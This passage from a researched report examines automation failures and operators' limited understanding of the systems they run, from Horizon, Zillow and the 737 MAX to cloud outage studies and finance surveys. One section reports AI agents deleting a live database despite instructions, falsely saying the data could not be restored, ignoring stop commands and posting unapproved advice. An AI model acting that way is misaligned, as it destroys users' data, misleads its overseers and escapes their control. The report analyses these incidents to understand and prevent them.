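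Individual bugs in Horizon were ordinary component failures, but the decision to treat its output as proof ruined people. Asian Voice's *Post Office scandal* (2025) reports the inquiry's findings that at least 13 suicides may be linked to the scandal and that ten other people attempted suicide. Horizon's programs could do only bookkeeping. A more capable program might have noticed four identical transfers in a row, so that bug reflects too little ability.

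### Warnings and the people who did not get them

In Robodebt and Horizon, people with the power to act received good warnings. This fits the argument by Kroll and colleagues that organisations usually know of the danger and fail to act on it. If they are right, clearer explanations of how the software worked would have done little to change leaders' decisions.

One reason not to take this too far is selection bias. Governments set up inquiries when they suspect wrongdoing, and only an inquiry with legal powers can find a buried legal opinion. Governments do not set up a Royal Commission when an agency makes an honest mistake, notices it and quietly pays people back. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how often concealment lies behind silent failures in general.

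The people who knew also depended on others not knowing. Cabinet approved Robodebt from a document that left out averaging. The Ombudsman accepted a false explanation, and ministers then cited the Ombudsman's report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. Juries convicted subpostmasters because jurors had no way to examine how Horizon worked. A lack of understanding among the people who are supposed to check a system can be as harmful as one among its operators, and it lets an operator continue a practice that it could not defend under informed questioning.

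Automation also greatly increased the number of bad decisions. In a week, Robodebt sent as many notices as the number of files caseworkers had reviewed in a year. It also removed from the process the caseworkers who might have phoned an employer and noticed a mistake.

All three cases count as serious on the scale in the first section. They come closer to "catastrophic" than the trading failures and outages do, but none clearly reaches it. Even if money that a government wrongly collects counts as lost property, A$746 million is well below the US$1 billion threshold. Fewer than 50 deaths may be linked to Horizon, although the total of deaths and injuries could pass 50 if serious psychiatric illness counts as injury. The criterion also requires a single incident, which makes it hard to apply to twenty years of separate prosecutions. If a long-running scheme should count as one incident, there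 is a reasonable case for ranking Horizon higher.

### Zillow

The property website Zillow lost its own money on homes it bought with offers that an algorithm helped to set. It began buying homes directly from owners in 2018, planning to make light repairs and resell them within months. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. On 2 November it wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million, because it had paid more than it now expected to get for them. It closed the home-buying business and announced that it would cut about a quarter of its staff. The chief executive, Rich Barton, said home prices had proved much harder to forecast than the company had expected.

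A buyer in this position can lose money with a model that is right on average. Suppose a group of homes are each worth $300,000, and the model values half of them $15,000 too high and half $15,000 too low. If the owners know what their homes are worth, they accept only the high offers, and the company overpays by $15,000 on every home it buys. A test of the model on all the homes would show no bias. While prices are rising quickly, the increase makes up for the overpayment. When growth slows, as it did in 2021, the losses appear only when the homes come up for sale, and by then the company has bought thousands more.

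Zillow's managers may have added to the problem. The Wall Street Journal reported that, in a push to buy more homes, they had raised offers above the algorithm's figures and limited the power of pricing experts to lower them. If so, the loss came partly from overruling people who understood the system, as well as from a lack of understanding. The algorithm's limited forecasting ability also contributed, since a better forecast would have reduced the loss. Opendoor, a rival with a similar business, avoided such a writedown in 2021 but took a larger one a year later, when prices fell.

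As with Knight Capital, much of Zillow's loss was a transfer, in this case to homeowners who sold to it at the top of the market. Its shareholders and about 2,000 employees did badly.

### AI agents that damaged their owners' systems

Zillow's algorithm only recommended prices, but an AI agent can also delete files, change settings and send messages, so its mistakes take effect immediately. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes agents that broke into other companies' systems during security tests. In the more mundane cases below, the agents had legitimate access to almost everything they damaged.

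In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an AI agent from the company Replit. Lemkin had told the agent several times not to change anything without permission, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then wrote that it could not restore the data. Lemkin tried the restore function, and it worked.

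In December 2025, an AWS service in China that customers use to track their spending was down for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon denied that AI was the cause and blamed user error. It said that an engineer's account had broader permissions than expected and that any developer tool could have caused the same problem.

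Amazon is probably right that an ordinary script could have deleted the same environment. But a permission that nobody intends to use matters more with an agent, because an agent chooses its own steps while a script follows the steps its author wrote. And "broader permissions than expected" means that the engineers did not know what they had given the agent the power to do. Amazon's defence therefore supports the claim that operators' ignorance is the danger, even though Amazon denies that AI was at fault.

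Two incidents involving Meta employees became public in early 2026. In one, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at the company, connected an agent called OpenClaw to a personal email inbox and told it to ask before acting. The inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation. In doing so, it lost the instruction, and it started deleting emails. Yue sent messages from a phone telling it to stop, but they had no effect, so Yue had to run to the computer to shut it down.

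The other incident, which The Information reported in March, began with a technical question on an internal forum. An engineer asked an agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted a reply without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the reply's incorrect advice, and for about two hours staff could see company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta confirmed the incident and said nobody had mishandled user data.

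| Incident | What the agent could do | How people found out | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Change and delete the live database | Quickly, because the app's data had gone | Restored from an earlier version |
| AWS | Whatever the engineer's account could do | Amazon gave no detection time | 13 hours in total |
| Yue's inbox | Delete email | While it was happening | Stopped by hand, after it had deleted many emails |
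| Meta's forum | Post a reply | The exposure lasted about two hours | Meta closed off the data again |

Lemkin and Yue both relied on written instructions, which work only if the agent remembers and follows them, when they needed a technical restriction. For example, a database account without permission to delete prevents deletions even if the agent forgets or ignores its instructions. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of test and live databases, which protects users even if the next model is no better at following instructions. AWS began to require a second person's review before engineers could change live systems.

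Limits on access would not have prevented the exposure at Meta, because the agent only gave bad advice and the person who followed it had all the necessary permissions. A company that restricts its agents to reading and recommending still depends on people to recognise bad recommendations, and the experiments on people who check agents' work suggest that many will miss them.

Most of these failures reflect too little capability, since a better model would be more likely to follow a freeze on changes, keep an important instruction when it compresses its memory, and give correct advice. But a less capable tool might also have been safer, because nobody would have let it run a database. Owners give agents more access as the agents improve. If a new model makes a tenth as many destructive mistakes on each system but its owner connects it to twenty times as many systems, the expected damage doubles,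 assuming each mistake does the same amount of harm.

None of these incidents did serious harm. It probably helped that the people who chose to use the agents, or their employers, bore most of the damage. Lemkin complained in public, and Replit announced changes within days. People wrongly accused under Robodebt and MiDAS also complained, but the agencies that could have stopped the harm were collecting money from them.

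## Flight control, weapons and nuclear warning

The AI agents in those cases mostly destroyed data. In 2018 and 2019 a much simpler program played a central part in two airliner crashes that killed 346 people.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose back down. When a vane on the side of the nose showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with a thumb switch, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS started again. The plane had two of these vanes, but MCAS used only one at a time.

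Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea on 29 October 2018, less than twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that the left angle-of-attack vane read 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. The flight-control software, MCAS, therefore kept pushing down the nose of a plane that was flying normally. The captain countered it more than twenty times, then handed over to the first officer, who countered it less strongly, and the plane dived. Two switches between the pilots' seats would have cut power to the motor that moved the tail. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew did not know it existed. They also faced false stall and airspeed warnings caused by the same vane.

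A different crew had flown the same plane with the same fault the night before, with an extra pilot riding in the cockpit. They used the two switches and continued to Jakarta. Their maintenance report did not mention the switches or the stall warning, so the next crew did not learn from it how they had handled the fault.

Boeing then told airlines about the fault and the remedy. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 tried that remedy, but the plane was flying so fast that they could not turn the tail back by hand. They restored electrical power to the tail, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. American and French investigators agreed that it was central to the crash, but objected that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to the crew, who had left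 the engines near take-off power.

Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the tail without setting off the other alarms that a faulty vane would cause. The crews faced the tail movement and those alarms at the same time.

As with Horizon, the operators' ignorance was partly the result of decisions by better-informed people. Congressional investigators found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the Federal Aviation Administration about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted one of them. After the first crash, the agency estimated that an unrepaired fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes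 over its lifetime, yet it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

MCAS was a very simple system that did what Boeing had specified. The repaired version compares both angle-of-attack vanes and acts only once each time the reading rises.

### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed in the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. According to France's accident investigation bureau, ice crystals briefly blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot switched itself off, as its designers intended, and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. One of the two co-pilots pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed about 3,000 feet and stalled. The airspeed readings returned to normal within about a minute of the autopilot disconnecting, but the crew never identified the stall, and the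 plane hit the water 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds without a break, then became misleading because the computers treated the angle readings as invalid below 60 knots and silenced it. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the plane sped up and the warning came back, and it stopped when he pulled the nose up. The co-pilots had also never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, and the captain, who had been resting, returned only after the plane had stalled.

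The pilots' errors were larger here than in the MAX crashes, since holding the plane level would probably have prevented the accident. The French investigators looked at more than a dozen earlier flights with similar icing, and those crews had all coped. The accident is still a good example of the trouble people have in experiments when they suddenly take over from failed automation.

Each of these three crashes killed more than 50 people, the threshold for a catastrophe. So the strong form of the claim is true in its narrowest sense, at least for MCAS, where the program itself forced the plane down. Automation has also made flying safer overall, and the rate of fatal airline accidents fell steeply over the decades as it spread.

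The same problems turn up in other flights. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) lists findings from Rayo and colleagues' re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. They found that automated systems can override a crew's attempts to fix a problem and can hide each other's faults. One system may also compensate for another until the plane reaches an unusual state that is even harder to recover from. Connections between systems can turn an apparent backup into a single point of failure. But flight crews also play a central part in resolving these problems, usually by changing which systems are on. The study covers only eighteen abnormal flights, so it can't show how often automation goes wrong.

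Woods traces concern about the underlying danger to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned about literal-minded machines in 1950. Like MCAS, such a machine acts correctly for the situation its data describe, which may not be the situation it is in.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot

On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracked and classified aircraft, had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing. But the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might, and fired about four minutes after the plane appeared on radar.

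Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) describes two ways this could have happened. First, the display did not show whether an aircraft was rising or falling, so the crew had to compare successive altitudes in their heads or on paper. An engineer with combat experience had argued heatedly for such an indicator in the 1970s. Second, Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a US Navy plane that was landing on an aircraft carrier. When the crew asked about the old number, they would have received information about the Navy plane.

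The track-number account describes the kind of interaction failure Perrow wrote about, but Ding argues that developers should have foreseen the risk and added an alert. He thinks military software causes accidents largely because contractors write it from fixed requirements and its users see it too late to change much. The 153-page report of the official inquiry into the Vincennes never mentioned RCA, which built Aegis.

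His clearest example is the Patriot missile defence system that failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in February 1991. The Scud killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, but it could not store one tenth exactly, and the small error added up:

3,600,000 tenths in 100 hours × 0.000000095 seconds = about 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched the wrong part of the sky. Specialists had found the problem and written a correction, which reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Restarting the computer would also have cleared the error. The Army had warned units about "very long run times" without telling them what length of time this meant.

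In 2003, Patriot batteries in the Iraq war shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The pilot of a third plane destroyed a battery whose radar had locked on to it. The British inquiry found that the crew that shot down the British jet had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Testers already knew that the system could mistake aircraft for missiles, but the Army had neither corrected this nor covered it in training. The loss of the American jet was harder to foresee. Several Patriot radars close together were tracking the same aircraft, and their combined pulses produced a false track of a ballistic missile.

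Ding's argument strongly challenges Perrow's view that such accidents are inevitable, but it does less to weaken the claim that operators' ignorance is dangerous. The soldiers at Dhahran understood far too little about their computer, even though an engineer could have fixed that with one sentence about restarting it every few hours. The argument does point to a different remedy, better communication between developers and users, which is much cheaper than redesigning a weapon. Ding offers one success as support. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, developers repaired flight-planning software within 12 hours with help from its users. One 17-day operation is thin evidence, and repairing missile software during a battle would be much riskier.

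### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead. Weapons experts identified fragments as parts of a Tomahawk missile, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have them.

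The school building was once part of a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps, but it was walled off at some point between 2013 and 2016. According to Just Security, the US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the school a military target, and a preliminary American inquiry concluded that US forces had probably hit it because of this outdated information.

The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump said the missile was probably Iranian. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, told Congress in May that the school strike "correlated" with an American one, and said the school stood on an active Guard Corps base. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November. An Israeli military spokesperson told Human Rights Watch (2026) that Israel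 was "not aware of" any strikes of its own in the area. Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the attack clearly violated the duty to distinguish civilian from military targets, and cites analyses suggesting that the attackers treated the school as a separate target.

The argument about automation centres on the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled program from Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior American officials who said that Maven helped to identify priority targets and choose weapons for the campaign. This does not show that Maven selected the school. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and that Claude, the Anthropic model that works with Maven, does not directly create targets. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officers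 and others who said that the base was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades. A search of Iranian business listings would have found the school.

Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir said there was no evidence against its software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web (June 2026).

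The most damaging reports concern warnings. CNN reported that senior commanders bypassed database alerts that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Its sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". Citing the same CNN reporting, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site but its findings never reached the targeting database. A letter from Senator Tim Kaine's office (2026) cites public reporting that an analyst had questioned the site's military label as early as 2019. If these reports are right, the missing link between the surveillance tool and the targeting database is an ordinary automation failure, but the decision to strike is a case of people ignoring a warning.

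Speed may still have contributed. O'Connor reports that US and Israeli forces, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. But people had chosen many of these targets long before. If rechecking a target took an hour, 42 analysts on duty at all times could have rechecked 1,000 in a day. The armed forces could have staffed that, so the pace of the strikes is a poor excuse for not rechecking the targets.

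Supporters of Maven argue that it makes strikes more accurate. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence for this. A rise in deaths after the military adopts a new system would not show that the system caused the rise either, because the number and type of strikes also change from war to war. The death toll at Minab is well above the threshold for a catastrophe, but until the Pentagon publishes its findings, it is not good evidence that automation can cause one.

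### Three false alarms

Nuclear warning systems have come closest to causing a far larger disaster. A missile from the Soviet Union would have taken about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine off the coast perhaps ten minutes. Officers had to detect an attack, check that it was real and contact the president within that time.

| Date | What went wrong | How far the response went | What ended it |
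|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A training scenario appeared on live American screens as a mass attack | Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president | Satellites and radars showed no missiles; about six minutes |
| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip put false missile counts into messages | Bomber crews started their engines | The counts made no sense and the warning centre had detected nothing; minutes |
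| 26 September 1983 | A Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for missile launches | An alarm in the satellite control bunker | The duty officer reported a false alarm; minutes |

In 1980 the North American air defence command, NORAD, constantly sent test messages to other command posts to show that its lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip turned some of the zeros into twos, and bomber crews started their engines. Staff at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, phoned NORAD and learned that it had no sign of an attack. The messages lacked a standard check for transmission errors, which would have caught the fault. NORAD left the equipment unchanged to see whether the error would recur. It did three days later, and the crews started their engines again.

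The Soviet duty officer in 1983 was Stanislav Petrov. The system reported one launch from the United States and then four more. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. He later put his confidence at about 50 percent. His decision was brave, but a different one might not have led to war. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet commanders would have wanted confirmation from other sources before launching.

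All three systems were simple by modern standards. More capable machines would not have made the alarms more dangerous; a better satellite system, for example, would have correctly identified the sunlight.

### Did the safeguards work?

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the American alarms and many other incidents, and concluded that the nuclear arsenal was less safe than its clean record suggested. He found that backups and tests had created some of the dangers, as the test messages did in 1980, and that organisations had often failed to learn from close calls because admitting them was embarrassing.

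On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida. Operators were running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. This weakens the idea that nobody could have foreseen the 1979 alarm, which Ding describes as a coincidence between training data and a brief circuit failure at a ground station. Operators had already mistaken a training attack for a real one 17 years earlier, and NORAD still had no reliable way to tell them apart.

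The false alarms can also be read the opposite way, as evidence that the human checks worked every time. Officers compared the screens with other evidence, Petrov used his judgement, and nobody launched a missile. People who believe in high-reliability organisations would expect this of trained crews with several sources of information. In response to the alarms, NORAD also moved its testing to a separate site and added error checks to its messages.

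This reading is persuasive for 1979 and 1980, because the fault was in the computers that passed on or displayed the warnings. The satellites and radars were working, and officers could check what they had detected. In 1983 the satellite system itself produced the false warning. Soviet radars could not yet have seen real missiles over the horizon, so for the first few minutes the only check was Petrov's idea of what an attack should look like. A false alarm that resembled a full-scale attack would have passed that check.

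### What near misses can show about probability

No false alarm has started a nuclear war in the 47 years since November 1979. If the annual chance of such a war is a constant *p*, the chance of avoiding one for 47 years is (1 − *p*)⁴⁷. This is 62 percent for an annual risk of 1 percent and 95 percent for a risk of 0.1 percent, so the record barely helps to choose between two estimates that differ by a factor of ten. Even with an annual risk of 6 percent, the chance of avoiding such a war would be about one in eighteen. The record is also biased, because if a war had killed most people, few would be left to estimate the risk.

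Near misses are evidence of how often the first step, a false alarm, happens. A 1980 Senate report counted 147 false alarms in eighteen months that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack was under way. The record is much weaker evidence of how often all the later checks would fail together.

Suppose a grave alarm occurs once every ten years and three checks each have one chance in ten of failing. If the failures are independent, the risk of disaster is 1 in 10,000 a year. But suppose one alarm in twenty comes during a crisis, and all three checks then fail because everyone already expects an attack. Those alarms alone make the risk 1 in 200 a year, fifty times higher. Both assumptions fit a history of a few alarms that people caught in time. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 did not come during a direct confrontation, so they are weak evidence about how the same officers would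 have behaved in October 1962.

Risk is easier to estimate in aviation because there are millions of flights to learn from, and investigators can compare a near miss with the accidents that followed similar faults. After one MAX crash, regulators could usefully estimate how many more to expect. Nobody can do the same for nuclear war, and an estimate that assumes each near miss had, say, a one-in-ten chance of causing war mostly restates that guess.

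## Incident collections and surveys

The cases so far are well documented because they did unusual damage. They show how operators lose control of automation, but not how often. Several groups of software researchers have tried to find out by collecting many outages and classifying them the same way. Regulators and software companies have instead surveyed firms about their experience.

### Six hundred cloud outages

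In *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (2016), Gunawi, Hao and colleagues studied 597 unplanned outages from 2009 to 2015 at 32 internet services, including Gmail, Netflix and parts of Amazon's cloud. For each month, they searched the web for each service's name and the word "outage" and read the first 30 results. At least four of the researchers reviewed each outage. They recorded a cause only if a news article or company report stated one, so 355 outages had no recorded cause.

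In the other 242 outages, the most common causes were upgrades (54), network failures (52) and software bugs (51), and some outages had more than one cause. Human error appeared in only 14. Gunawi and colleagues note that automation can move mistakes from operators into scripts, as when a faulty upgrade script reinstalled machines that were still in use.

They also asked why backups had not prevented the outages. A backup helps only if the system detects the fault, switches over correctly and has a working spare. They found failures at each of these steps. In one outage, the main network device and its spare had the same memory error. Many upgrades had passed their tests and caused problems only when they ran with the rest of the system.

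These findings fit Perrow's theory, but the researchers did not record whether each part met its specification or whether the operators understood what was happening. Many of the 597 outages were also unexplained. Upgrades contributed to at least 9 percent of the total, and the share would be 69 percent if they contributed to every unexplained outage.

### Failures between systems that work

Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Fail through the Cracks*, searched 55 public incident reports for interaction failures between cloud systems: 20 recent ones from Google's cloud, 20 from Microsoft's, and all 15 of AWS's detailed summaries. They judged that 11 of the 55 incidents, or 20 percent, were interaction failures. These lasted from 10 minutes to 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes.

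In one incident, a monitoring program was no longer registered, so it reported that Google's system for identifying users was using no resources. A second program used that zero as its forecast of demand and cut the system's share of computing power. This caused an outage that spread to YouTube and Gmail.

The 20 percent figure is rough. The 55 reports are not a random sample, because cloud companies mostly publish reports on their worst incidents. Even if the sample were random, the true share could easily be anywhere from 12 to 32 percent.

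Those reports give few technical details, so Tang and colleagues also studied bug reports from seven open-source data programs that companies often run together. Two researchers independently classified each of 360 reports, and a senior colleague helped settle disagreements. They found 120 interaction failures, a third of the total. This is not a general rate either, because they had selected reports that mentioned at least two of the programs. In a typical case, the storage program HDFS gave the size of a compressed file as −1, and Spark, which analyses data, rejected any file with a negative size.

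Something crashed in 89 of the 120 cases, and Tang and colleagues conclude that most of the failures were not especially hard to diagnose. This matters for the comprehension-centred threat model because an engineer may quickly find a fault even when nobody predicted how two programs would interact. However, the researchers excluded bug reports that developers had not yet resolved, so the failures that were hardest to diagnose may be missing. Silent failures are also less likely to be reported.

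Many of these interactions were unforeseen because nobody had looked for them. Only 6 percent of Spark's integration tests, which check how parts work together, covered other systems that Spark depends on. When the researchers built a tool to test Spark with Hive, a program that manages tables of data, they found 15 new mismatches. That supports Leveson's view that analysts can find such flaws in advance, at least when they have access to both systems.

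### Outages that keep themselves going

A metastable failure continues after its trigger is gone, because the system's attempts to recover keep it overloaded. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Another program briefly slows the service down, so some requests time out and customers' programs send them again. These retries slow the service further, until every request fails and the programs send each one twice.

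| Stage | Capacity per second | New requests | Retries | Total load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 1,000 | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Something slows the service | 600 | 700 | Rising to 700 | Rising to 1,400 |
| The slowdown ends | 1,000 | 700 | 700 | 1,400 |
| Operators turn some customers away | 1,000 | 450 | 450, then falling | 900, then falling |

The last row is an added illustration. While customers send every request twice, the service can catch up only if new requests fall below 500 a second, although it used to handle 700 easily. Until then it runs at full capacity but does no useful work, because the customers' programs have stopped waiting for the answers (Brooker, 2021). AWS's lease manager collapsed in this way in October 2025.

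Nathan Bronson and colleagues, who named this type of failure in 2021, wrote that the root cause is often a feature meant to improve efficiency or reliability. Retrying requests, for example, helps when one in a thousand fails but does harm when they all fail. Another example is a cache, which stores recent answers. If a cache answers 90 percent of requests, a database that can handle 300 a second can support a service that receives 3,000. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times what it can handle.

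Engineers often know about this danger and accept it because running with so much spare capacity would be expensive. According to Huang and colleagues, they usually can't work out how close a large system is to collapse. These failures therefore result partly from a risk engineers chose to take and partly from their limited understanding of the system.

Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, about 3.5 percent of the reports, although several descriptions were too vague to be certain. But such failures caused at least 4 of AWS's 15 major outages in a decade. The 21 failures lasted from about ten minutes to more than three days, most commonly 4 to 10 hours, and retries sustained more than half of them.

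Metastable failures are thus rare overall but common among the worst outages. This is partly true by definition, because a failure that outlasts its trigger tends to be long, and long outages get public reports. Tang and colleagues probably read about most of the AWS outages in this study, so the two studies are not fully independent. An outage can also be of both types, so the two studies' percentages cannot be added.

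The researchers also studied a metastable failure inside Twitter, where they had access to internal records. During a test with heavy traffic, a service began to fail. Its success rate kept falling even after operators had cut the load to more than 20 percent below what the service had handled before the test. The rate stopped falling only after they had turned away enough traffic, and it stayed below its target until they restarted the service. Waiting jobs had filled the memory, so the program spent more time cleaning up memory, which slowed the jobs further. Huang and colleagues report that similar incidents had happened many times. Engineers had responded by speeding up other services, changing memory settings or adding servers, which made the system less vulnerable but left this loop in place. This case is better evidence of a comprehension gap than the public reports, but it comes from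 one company.

Bronson and colleagues, in a summary reproduced in Fission's *DistSys February 2022* (2022), write that these failures are "much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict". Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, write that testing alone cannot find them, because there are too many combinations of settings and conditions to try. But they show how an engineer can build a simplified model of a service to predict when it would be vulnerable. *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) presents a method that detects self-sustaining failures by deliberately introducing faults and tracing how they spread. If such methods work on large systems, engineers will be able to foresee more of these failures.

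### Collections of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports, covers a much wider range of harms than the outage studies. It includes both the booksellers' price spiral and MiDAS, which wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. Counting its entries would give those two cases similar weight. The number of entries can also rise when journalists become more interested in AI, even if AI fails no more often.

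Cemri and colleagues' study of AI agent teams, described earlier, classified failures more systematically. But the agents were working on test tasks, so the study can't show how often agents fail in real work or how much damage they do there.

### What financial firms say they understand

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports on a survey of 118 firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British finance. Among those that used AI or planned to within three years, 46 percent said they had only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they used, and 34 percent claimed a "complete understanding". The gaps were mostly in models that firms had bought from other companies.

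Firms said that 55 percent of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous. Of the firms using AI, 81 percent had some method of explaining its output, such as ranking which facts about a customer most affected a prediction. These methods can help explain why a model rejected a loan application, but they do not show how the model will interact with a bank's other software.

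The 46 percent figure does not measure the comprehension gap as defined here, because the gap depends on what operators need to know and how quickly. Partial understanding may be enough for a tool that sorts internal documents, and firms rated 62 percent of their uses as having little impact on the business. The answers are also self-assessments. In the experiments on people who check AI-written code, participants were almost as confident about the defects they missed as about those they fixed.

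The next survey, DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (October 2026), covered 196 firms, 105 of which completed the full version, which included questions about AI agents. Of those 105, 80 percent had deployed agents. Only 2 percent, or about two firms, had given them broad autonomy, but 46 percent had agents that could take actions within fixed rules. The booksellers' programs also followed fixed rules, so low autonomy does not rule out interaction failures.

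Firms had bought 53 percent of the AI systems they considered most important from outside suppliers, up from 35 percent in 2024, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on a Financial Times report. Only 24 percent of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81 percent relied mainly on suppliers' assurances that the systems were safe.

The figures of 34 and 24 percent, from surveys two years apart, do not establish that the share of firms with a good understanding fell, because the second covers only bought systems. The regulators also warned that the firms and the scope had changed between surveys. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) notes that participation was voluntary, and a firm answering its own regulator has reason to appear in control.

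Survey results can vary widely depending on which firms are included. According to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, an official survey in early 2025 found that 21 percent of finance and property firms had adopted AI. In the regulators' 2024 survey, 75 percent of respondents had.

### Two alarming surveys

In autumn 2026 two surveys produced much more worrying headlines. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on one by Undo, which sells debugging tools. Undo questioned 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August. The leaders worked on complex software that their companies depended on, so the sample was not typical of all businesses. Eighty-one percent said their organisation had experienced a production incident or service outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months.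 The leaders surveyed also said that 35 percent of AI-generated code went live before their teams fully understood it.

Undo has a commercial interest in these results, since companies with more bugs need more debugging. The question covered any "production incident", which may be much less serious than an outage, and an incident linked to an AI tool was not necessarily caused by it. Managers estimated the 35 percent figure, and they may not know what their engineers understand.

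Even if every answer was accurate, the 81 percent figure is weak evidence of how risky AI-written code is, because it also depends on how many changes companies release. A company that releases 1,000 AI-written changes in six months, each with a one in 600 chance of causing an incident, has an 81 percent chance of at least one incident. A company that releases 10,000 has the same chance if the risk per change is only one in 6,000. The survey would also need a comparison with human-written code, because large companies had many incidents before AI coding tools existed.

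The other headline, *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*, is from an article on the technology site TechRadar (Cawley, 2026). According to the headline, the agents also affected the firms' business or customers. TechRadar tags the article with the name of Dataiku, an AI software company, which suggests that Dataiku was behind the survey but does not establish who paid for it. "Gone rogue" could describe anything from an unwanted email to a deleted database, and a firm with one bad agent out of a thousand would count the same as a firm whose only agent failed. The figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents fail or how much harm they do.

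### Counting only the failures

Incident collections have a similar problem. They leave out the systems that worked, so on their own they cannot show whether poorly understood systems have accidents more often. Suppose 50 of 1,000 automated pipelines have accidents in a year, and operators poorly understood 40 of those 50. The incident reports would be the same whether operators poorly understood 800 of the 1,000 pipelines or only 500. If it was 800, the accident rate is 5 percent for both the poorly understood pipelines and the rest, so understanding made no difference. If it was 500, the rate is 8 percent for the poorly understood pipelines and 2 percent for the rest.

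Collections also depend on what companies choose to reveal. One social media service in the study by Gunawi and colleagues averaged 23 outages a year, far more than most, mainly because the company itself announced so many. Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis* (2019) says that providers more often give little or no explanation, and sometimes do not admit to an outage at all. It mentions calls for mandatory reporting but considers such a requirement unlikely. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), which offers open data on when services were available, notes that public bodies evaluate the reliability of cars but that cloud services have no standard evaluation.

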